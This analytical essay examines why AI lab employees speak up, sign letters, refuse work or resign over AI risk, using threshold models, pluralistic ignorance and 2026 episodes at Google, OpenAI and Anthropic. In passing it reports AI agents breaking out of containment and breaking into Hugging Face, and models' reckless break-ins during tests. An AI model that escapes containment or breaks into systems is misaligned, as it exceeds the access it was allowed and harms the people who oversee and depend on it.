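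Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whom you ask. A researcher who thinks nobody can control superintelligence gains nothing by being the only one to build it. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, seems to agree, since he wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". An executive who expects his own company to build AI safely and make a fortune may value being the only builder at 5 or more. Axios chose the prisoner's dilemma because a company or country that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat, but stopping alone is also the worst result in a stag hunt. An employee may even be in a stag hunt while her employer is in a prisoner's dilemma, so she would stop if others did and the company would not.

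### One person's threshold

With more than two people, it matters who moves first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but the model applies to any act that is easier when others do it too, such as publicly objecting to a project.

Imagine 100 employees whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 objects without waiting for anyone. That prompts the person with threshold 1 to object, the two of them prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have objected.

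If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still objects, but nobody joins, because everyone else is now waiting for at least two objectors. The two groups of employees are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but a reporter would describe a staff revolt in the first and a lone eccentric in the second.

More generally, let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If *r* people have acted, *F*(*r*) people will be willing to act next, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. With the original thresholds, *F*(*r*) = *r* + 1 until everyone has joined. After the change, *F*(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person has acted.

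Such a perfect chain is contrived, but Granovetter found the same fragility with more realistic numbers. Suppose that thresholds follow a bell curve and the average employee waits for 25 others to act. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds vary, is 12, about four people out of 100 end up acting. If it is 13, nearly all of them do. A survey that measured only the average employee's level of worry would not reveal the difference between these two workforces.

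In the model, one objection among a hundred is not necessarily worth a hundredth of the total. The employee whose threshold rose from 1 to 2 held back 98 other people and could not have known it. Glover noticed the same problem with his spirals. It also means that someone who speaks up hoping to set off a chain will usually be disappointed.

In Granovetter's model, people also become more willing to act as more others do, which isn't always true. Before a protest march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and three colleagues asked more than a thousand university students how many of their fellow students they expected to join, then told some of them how many were planning to. Students who learned that they had guessed too low became less likely to march, apparently because they felt less needed. An employee who sees a thousand names under a letter may likewise conclude that hers isn't needed.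 Refusing to do a piece of work probably fits the model better, because a manager can easily dismiss one person who refuses but not fifty. Nobody has measured AI researchers' thresholds for signing or refusing.

### What silence seems to mean

People can respond only to what they see others do, and at work they mostly see others working. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately reject something but believe that most of the others accept it. For example, students at Princeton saw one another drinking but not one another's misgivings about it, and Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that they were on average less comfortable with the heavy drinking on campus than they thought the typical student was.

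An AI researcher can make the same mistake. She knows that her own silence comes from dread or a feeling that objecting is useless, but she assumes that her silent colleague at the next desk is content, and he assumes the same about her.

The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure "preference falsification". He used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. People who hated their governments pretended to support them, so each of them overestimated how much support the governments had. This was part of why the governments looked permanent. In a survey soon after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5% of East Germans said they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

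The comparison with AI companies is limited because East Germans hid their discontent, whereas many AI researchers and their chief executives talk freely about the risk of catastrophe. If the researchers are hiding anything, it is more likely to be what they would do about that risk. A researcher may know that half her team puts the chance of extinction at 10% but not know whether any of them would refuse a task because of it.

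A colleague may also be silent because they agree with the company. In the 2024 survey, researchers who called AGI inevitable were also more likely to want it soon. To show that lab employees misread one another, someone would have to ask them privately what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be free to work outside the home. Almost nine in ten said yes, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The economists then told a random half the true figure. These men were about nine percentage points more likely than the rest to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later more of their wives had applied for jobs and gone to interviews.

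That gives some hope that frank conversation would change what lab employees do. But the German consumers in Danzer and Holzmann's experiment also overestimated other people's selfishness, and correcting them did not weaken the effect of the waste excuse. A Saudi husband who learned the truth could also act on it alone, whereas an AI researcher who learns that her colleagues share her fears still has to persuade her company, which faces competition from rivals.

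### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Two open letters from 2026 were explicitly meant to show AI employees where others stood. The earlier one came out of a dispute over military contracts, in which the Pentagon wanted AI companies to make their models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon began negotiating with Google and OpenAI instead.

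Employees of those two companies responded with a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports the signers' central argument that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by making each afraid that its rival would agree first. They wrote that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand", and asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and refuse together. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* also quotes their aim of creating "shared understanding and solidarity".

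This is close to a textbook stag hunt. The signers assumed that both companies preferred to refuse and that each was wavering only because it expected the other to give in.

By the evening of Thursday 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter. By 10 March the number was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar put it at almost a thousand. A chain of thresholds would produce such growth, but the growth is weak evidence of one. The dispute was front-page news that week, and many people may have signed because they had just heard about the letter, regardless of how many others had signed. Even a thousand people was a small share of the staff, since OpenAI had somewhat fewer than 10,000 employees and Google's parent company had nearly 200,000.

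OpenAI made its own agreement the day after those first counts. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. That afternoon OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was taking shape, and he announced it a few hours later (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He told staff that the government was willing to write OpenAI's limits into the contract, including bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. He also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

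By the following Tuesday, Altman had conceded that the rush looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was adding to the agreement to make its principles clear, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). The staff letter may have contributed to that change, but customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

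Google followed in April. More than 580 of its employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a new letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed its deal at 4 p.m. on the Monday they appealed to him, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the contract only advises against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI had obtained some contractual guarantee on surveillance and Google had not. Each company that signed made signing easier for the next. Google could now say that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed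 to similar terms, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

The signers told one another where they stood, and both companies accepted the military work anyway. Ignorance of one another's positions does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's limits before he made his deal, so Google and Anthropic knew his position. But the Pentagon could reward a company that agreed and punish one that refused alone. It labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. That made stopping alone even worse and gave the other companies a reason to accept, so while the employees may have been in a stag hunt, their executives were in something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

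Employers can also influence how much employees know about one another. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Project Maven in 2018, told Fortune that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told the magazine that some colleagues had never heard of the April letter. In Granovetter's terms, this deters action as well as raising everyone's threshold would, because an objection can't encourage people who don't see it. A third of the letter's signers also asked to remain anonymous, for fear of retaliation.

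### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter published on 28 July had more than 1,100 names by the end of its first day. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

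Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate the share of each company's staff who had signed the open letter by that evening. His figures, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, appear below. Beside them is the share of signers who withheld their names, counted from a copy of the list saved the same day.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Signers who were anonymous |
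|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 18% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 35% |

The LinkedIn totals include salespeople, recruiters, lawyers and former employees who haven't updated their profiles, so the share among researchers is probably higher. Google's figure is the least reliable because its denominator seems to cover only DeepMind and related teams, while some signers work elsewhere, such as in Google's cloud business. Counting every employee of Google's parent company would put the share at about 0.1%. thezvi thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and the most prominent researchers were much more likely to sign than the 4% average suggests.

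The 96% who did not sign may have disagreed, never heard of the letter, feared the consequences or thought it pointless. Nobody can tell these groups apart from the outside, and colleagues misread one another in situations like this.

Two signers described the letter as a remedy for that. One was Schulman, in his remark about common knowledge. He added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the labs, in China as well as the United States, see that everyone else wants to slow down too.

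Private assurances would not have the same effect as public ones. Suppose two researchers would each refuse a task if the other did, and a friend privately tells each of them that the other is willing to refuse. Neither knows that the other has been told, so either might still fear that her colleague expects to be alone and will back out. If the friend tells them together, that fear disappears. A public list of names works the same way, since everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too. Anonymous signatures do this less well, because they add to the total without identifying a colleague to talk to.

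It is harder to say what the list made common knowledge, because its text committed signers to so little that people with different views could sign it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing AI without proper care could do more harm than good.

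thezvi considers this a strength. In his view the organisers did well to separate preparing for a slowdown from calling for one, to write "pace" where others had written "pause", and to leave out the full extent of the danger. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants superintelligence research to stop, thought the result was too soft. He argued that the phrase "emerging risks" lets readers think of models that break out of test environments while signers think of machines that replace humanity. If he is right, the letter got more names at the price of making it less clear what they had agreed on.

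The signatures also don't seem to have started a chain reaction. Their number rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August, the figure in a post by Willison (2026), and Fortune still counted just over 1,300 in September. The organisers had evidently gathered most of the names in private. If a thousand visible names had been enough to persuade many of the remaining 25,000 employees to sign, the total should have kept climbing. Perhaps most people's thresholds were higher than 5% of the staff, or perhaps those who cared had already signed and the rest lost interest as the news moved on.

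OpenAI's staff have moved together much faster than this. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter within days threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, they had valuable shares to protect, and they were backing a popular leader. None of this would be true of employees who threatened to leave unless their company slowed down.

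### What a signature reveals

Sceptics doubt that the July letter shows much about what its signers would do, because signing carried little risk. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. An employee who signs a statement that her chief executive supports is not dissenting in any ordinary sense. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

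The request also didn't require signers to change their own work. A researcher could sign it and go back to speeding up the automation of AI research the next day. The government would have to act first, then other governments, and until then nobody had promised anything. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* calls a pause button a wholly inadequate response that appeals mainly because it is hard to object to. It blames the industry for convincing itself, and much of Washington, that stopping is impossible.

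The letter may even have strengthened that conviction. In it, more than a thousand people with inside knowledge stated publicly that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An employee who had wondered whether her company might stop by itself could reasonably have become more certain that it would not. Amodei, one of the signers, still ruled out a pause four months later, in the essay that Lifland criticised.

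Game theory gives the sceptics some support. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises can be uninformative even in a stag hunt. In the example with companies A and B, if A has secretly decided to continue, it still prefers B to stop, because being the only builder is worth 3 and racing is worth 2. A would therefore say that it favours stopping whether or not it means to, so B learns nothing. A signature becomes informative when someone who did not mean it would have refused to sign, for instance because signing was risky or bound the signer to do something. Conditional commitments are attractive because they can make signatures informative in this way.

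The sceptical case can be overstated, though. Almost a quarter of the signers hid their names, so many evidently thought that signing carried some risk, even if only abuse from strangers online. The share was highest at Google, where about a third had also signed the April letter anonymously. A few signers criticised their employers under their own names, including Swante Scholz of Google, who wrote that he worried his company was adding to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

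The letter also surprised well-informed outsiders. thezvi took it as strong evidence that support for action was greater than people like him had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, became more optimistic about how governments and companies would handle the technology. If people who follow these companies for a living had underestimated the staff's concern, some of the staff probably had too. But no one asked employees beforehand how many colleagues they expected to sign, so how badly they had misjudged one another is unknown.

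The list also did not reach the people whose silence matters most to the inevitability belief. thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. Signers often gave Chinese companies as the reason nobody could stop alone, but critics in China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The same article reports that several chief executives suddenly began calling for a slowdown in September, after one of Anthropic's leading researchers resigned. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation prompted them, and the escape of OpenAI's agents was still fresh in people's minds. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that month, was one of the 1,134 people on the list in July, but his name attracted no particular attention then.

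## What AI lab employees have done with their concerns

Signing the July letter required little of most signatories. A smaller number of employees have done something harder by refusing work, criticising their company in public or resigning, and some have lost their jobs. These cases don't show how many worried colleagues did nothing, but they do show what employees lost by acting, what they achieved, and when people brought up inevitability.

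### Refusing the work at Google

In September 2017, Google agreed to supply software for Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Most employees learned of the contract the following spring. About 4,000 eventually signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

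The signers anticipated the objection that other companies would do the work anyway. They wrote that Microsoft and Amazon's participation "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", referring to the risk to its reputation and its ability to recruit. They also argued on moral grounds that Google could not outsource the responsibility for its technologies to third parties. Both arguments apply even if somebody else would have analysed the footage.

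Nine influential Google engineers went further that year and refused to build an "air gap", which keeps a government customer's data on machines physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, and Bloomberg reported that managers postponed it. The company had plenty of other programmers, but whoever took over the task would have known that nine respected colleagues had refused it.

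In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the Maven contract lapse the following March. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The employees who protested had changed what Google did, but they did not stop the work across the industry. Palantir took over much of it and built the Maven Smart System, for which the US Army awarded it a $480 million contract in 2024. Anduril, Microsoft and Amazon also worked on parts of Maven.

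The Maven protest gave supporters who wanted Google to stay out of the "business of war", as the letter put it, much of what they asked for. It did less for those who wanted to keep the technology from the Pentagon, since it achieved at most a delay, and nobody outside the programme can say how long that was. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, name Maven as a high-profile case in which protest halted a project. But across the 43 disputes they analysed, they found success "often partial, reversible, or limited in scope", and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a victory, while the other side is supposed to be carrying out its promise.

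Google deleted the pledge about weapons from its principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should lead. The 2018 signers had rejected a similar argument. Protest had also become riskier for employees by then, as Google had fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The staff who appealed to Pichai over classified work in April 2026 were therefore asking for something that earlier employees had won and Google had since withdrawn.

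### Warning the public about OpenAI

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that they had signed it. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when AGI arrived. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement and expected the refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the terms, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause allowing OpenAI to take back vested shares, and that the company had never taken back anyone's. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature. Within about a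 week of Vox's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, which also removed the threat to Kokotajlo's shares. Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar non-disparagement promises and said the company was removing them.

No one seems to have defended OpenAI's exit terms by saying that another company would have imposed them anyway, and the argument would have made no sense. OpenAI could drop the clause on its own without losing much ground in the AI race, which probably explains much of why it acted so quickly. The publicity also helped, since a company that asks the public to trust it with AGI can hardly defend buying its critics' silence.

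On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of how the companies handle risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. One of them, Neel Nanda, said he had nothing to warn about himself and was supporting the principle.

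The signers wrote that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold" AI companies "accountable to the public". Their claim that employees matter runs against the inevitability belief.

The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and valued debate, and lawmakers later considered legal protection for employees who speak out. The letter had less immediate effect than the article about exit terms. The signers were asking several companies at once to give up control over what their staff may reveal, and the companies were not forced to answer for an embarrassing document.

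### Resigning, and moving to a rival

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He was 75 and at the end of his career, which may have made it easier to call the thought an excuse.

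In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI working on the alignment of superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He then joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in the same week and founded another company to build superintelligence safely. Both went on to work at companies developing advanced AI, as Anthropic's founders had done after leaving OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. That choice makes sense for someone who thinks the technology is coming and wants careful people to build it, so the belief in inevitability may sometimes affect where people go after they resign rather than whether they resign.

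Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI, also moved to Anthropic, partly because of its reputation for taking safety seriously, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. On 8 September 2026, he resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he was leaving the industry altogether.

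Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic carried on for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is the argument for having a careful company at the frontier, and Coxon left because of it. He concluded that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that does most things better than people. He also urged other researchers not to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'".

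The former employee in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about pressure to cut corners later. He had no violation to report, so even a good reporting channel would have been of little use to him. He also said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. This is a small sign of wishful forecasting inside a lab, though it is one person's impression after a short stay.

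Anthropic employees' shares begin to vest after six months, and Coxon told Axios he left after four. Critics put his stay at six weeks, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog. He kept his shares in OpenAI, and his warning could only hurt their value. Leaving two months before vesting, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, was still a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than Kokotajlo was prepared to make.

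### The people who agreed with him

Current staff had mostly stayed silent about previous resignations, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered this one the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his reply, "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

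Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building AI because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible companies that would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He also wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". His own reason for staying was the hope that his safety research would lower the chance of extinction.

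Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how dangerous AI systems are. Some news reports mistakenly counted him as another serving employee who agreed with Coxon. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the choice his former colleagues think they face. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton doesn't dispute that they would be replaced this way. He left because he thinks the companies' incentives won't change while outsiders can't see what happens inside, and that METR can help change that.

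Marks and Coxon could agree on every fact and still both choose reasonably, because they did different jobs. Suppose that a researcher who trains more capable models adds *a* to the danger, and that a replacement would do a share *h* of the same work. By leaving she lowers the danger by

(1 − *h*)*a* + *w*,

where *w* is whatever her warning achieves. If *h* is close to 1 the first term nearly disappears, but leaving still does no harm. A safety researcher who removes *b* from the danger is in a different position. Her departure helps only if

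*w* > (1 − *h*)*b*.

Suppose a model trainer's work adds 10 arbitrary units of danger and a safety researcher's work removes 10. If a new hire would do 90% of the trainer's work, her leaving removes 1 unit, plus whatever her warning removes. If a new hire would do only half of the safety researcher's work, her leaving adds 5 units, so it reduces the danger only if her warning removes more than 5. The belief that they would be replaced therefore removes most of the trainer's reason to leave, and it gives the safety researcher a reason to stay if her successor would be worse.

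This reasoning could fail because the safety researcher estimates *b* herself and has a motive to set it high. Safety work can also make models easier to sell and make a company that is speeding up the race look more respectable. The true *b* would then be lower than the effect of her research alone, or even negative. Hubinger's and Marks's position is coherent, but it depends on *b*, which outsiders can't check.

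The resignation's effects are easier to see in politics than at the companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg warns against reading the size of the reaction as a sign that the claim was stronger than earlier ones, because the public had turned against data centres during the year and a post that spreads early can keep spreading because many people have already seen it.

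Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. But Coxon had said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and Amodei's September essay says that pacing does not mean halting training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra eleven days earlier. Coxon's warning changed the public conversation considerably but had very little effect on training runs, at least at first.

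### Dissenting inside OpenAI

Just over three weeks after Coxon left, news broke that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

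Each described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was about how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Balesni that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never did.

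OpenAI rejected their account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. In an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations that the company keep its models' behaviour open to human monitoring, honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and let its researchers talk freely with external ones.

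Outsiders can't decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, so its case can't be checked, though employers often have legal reasons for not publishing such details. The researchers have an interest in saying they were punished for caring about safety. Both sides could be partly right, if the three broke rules that OpenAI enforces less strictly against people who cause it less trouble. The episode resembles the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said OpenAI fired him for sharing a document with outside researchers after he criticised its security to the board, and OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the cause.

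For colleagues deciding whether to speak, not knowing why OpenAI fired someone may matter more than the actual reason. If OpenAI had described the breach precisely, others could avoid it. Since it didn't, a researcher whose job includes talking to outside evaluators can't know which conversation would get her fired. Wang drew the same conclusion for her former colleagues, writing that "you could be next, without being told why".

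None of the published accounts of this dispute mentions inevitability. The three asked only for things within OpenAI's power, and OpenAI said it agreed with all of their requests.

### Whether the belief explains who acted

The belief that AI development is inevitable is a better argument against refusing work or resigning than against reporting a specific wrong, so it should come up mainly where people objected to the work itself, and in these cases it does.

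| Case | Could the company fix it alone? | Did inevitability come up? | Did the company change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Maven, 2018 | Its own part, yes | Yes, and the signers rejected it | Yes, until 2025 |
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, within about a week |
| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Mostly | No | Little at first |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | No | Yes, on both sides | Little at first |
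| OpenAI's dismissals, 2026 | Yes | Not in the published accounts | It agreed with the advice and kept the dismissals |

The pattern in the third column is weaker evidence than it looks because it follows partly from what the words mean. People would hardly use "someone else will build it" to defend an abusive contract. The table also includes only people who acted, so it can't show that the belief discouraged anyone else. With only five cases, any other pattern could be due to chance.

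The people around Coxon provide a somewhat better test, because they worked in the same industry, saw the same incidents and agreed about the danger. Coxon left and described "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep one's head down. He was fairly hopeful that the American companies could agree to slow down, since he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement more viable. Marks and Hubinger stayed, and Marks explained that developers continue partly because they fear less responsible rivals. Of these three, the one who resigned was the one who doubted that the race had to continue. But Benton shared the fear of less conscientious replacements and left anyway, for work he thought was more useful.

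These exchanges also count against a strong version of the theory. Hubinger and Marks stayed at a company in the race and still told the public that it had no reliable way to control what it was building. Whatever they believe about rivals didn't keep them quiet. Perhaps the belief discourages people from leaving but not from talking, at least at a company whose chief executive says much the same. But they spoke only after Coxon did, and in Granovetter's model, until one person speaks, someone with a threshold of one looks the same as a colleague who will stay silent.

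An employee who kept quiet about a fixable flaw would leave no letter or resignation post. A company's best chance of finding such a case is to ask staff confidentially, after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, whether they had noticed the weak containment beforehand and what they did about it.

### Other reasons to stay and keep quiet

Money could explain much of the behavior attributed to the inevitability belief. Employees with shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars lose a great deal if they leave too early or if their warnings lower its value. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

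In a discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee who holds shares wrote that the shares don't affect their decisions "that much", and that directing the money to good causes is worth the conflict of interest. The employee had thought fairly seriously about irrevocably pledging all of it to charity. The comment is candid, but people are poor judges of what influences them. Marks named both commercial incentives and the race, but didn't say how much each counts.

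An employee protecting the value of her shares would probably stay quiet about anything that could hurt the company, including a falsified test. One who thinks the outcome is settled would probably stay quiet mainly about whether to build AI. Money should also matter much less once employees can sell their shares. If resignations over safety jump when staff are first allowed to sell on the stock market, money was holding people back. If almost nobody leaves, belief in inevitability looks like a better explanation, though so does liking the job.

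Contracts explain part of the silence before May 2024, particularly among people who had left OpenAI. Less than three weeks after Vox described OpenAI's exit terms, five of its former employees signed *A Right to Warn* by name. The timing suggests that the terms had been holding some people back, but a scandal about silencing critics would also have encouraged critics to speak. Non-disparagement agreements mainly bind people after they leave, so they can't explain why a current employee who thinks a training run is dangerous keeps preparing it.

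Of the rival explanations, fear of retaliation has the clearest support. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter hid their names, but most of the OpenAI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave theirs. Employees seem more afraid of opposing their employer than of talking about the danger of AI. After the October dismissals, that fear may have grown strongest among safety researchers who work with outsiders. Fear and the inevitability belief could therefore keep people quiet about different things. The same employee might not question the building of superintelligence because it seems pointless, and might not tell an evaluator about a flaw because it seems risky.

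People who are worried about AI most easily overlook honest disagreement as an explanation for employees' inaction. An employee who thinks the risk is tiny has no concern to suppress. Coxon says roughly this about OpenAI, where he thought many people had not taken in the stakes. Many experts outside the labs also interpreted the summer's incidents differently. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that they had generally been "security incidents", and that better security might be the more attainable place to start. In July, Anthropic blamed three break-ins by its models mainly on badly run tests, but in September, after finding a fourth, it stressed the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

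The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, because their abilities are uneven and limited. That reason has held up poorly, and OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models in the same week. But his other argument doesn't depend on that reason. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow kind of system, agents with hacking tools and few constraints that run for days without supervision. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building those agents with almost no effect on their revenue. If he is right about the revenue, "someone else will build it" is a weak defence of this work, because a company would give up little by stopping.

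Disagreement about the risk can't explain why worried employees stay, though. Marks says concern rises with seniority, and Hubinger puts the risk above 10%. If staff stayed because they thought AI was safe, the most worried should be the most likely to leave. Some senior people have left, but those who stay after publicly giving such an estimate must have another reason.

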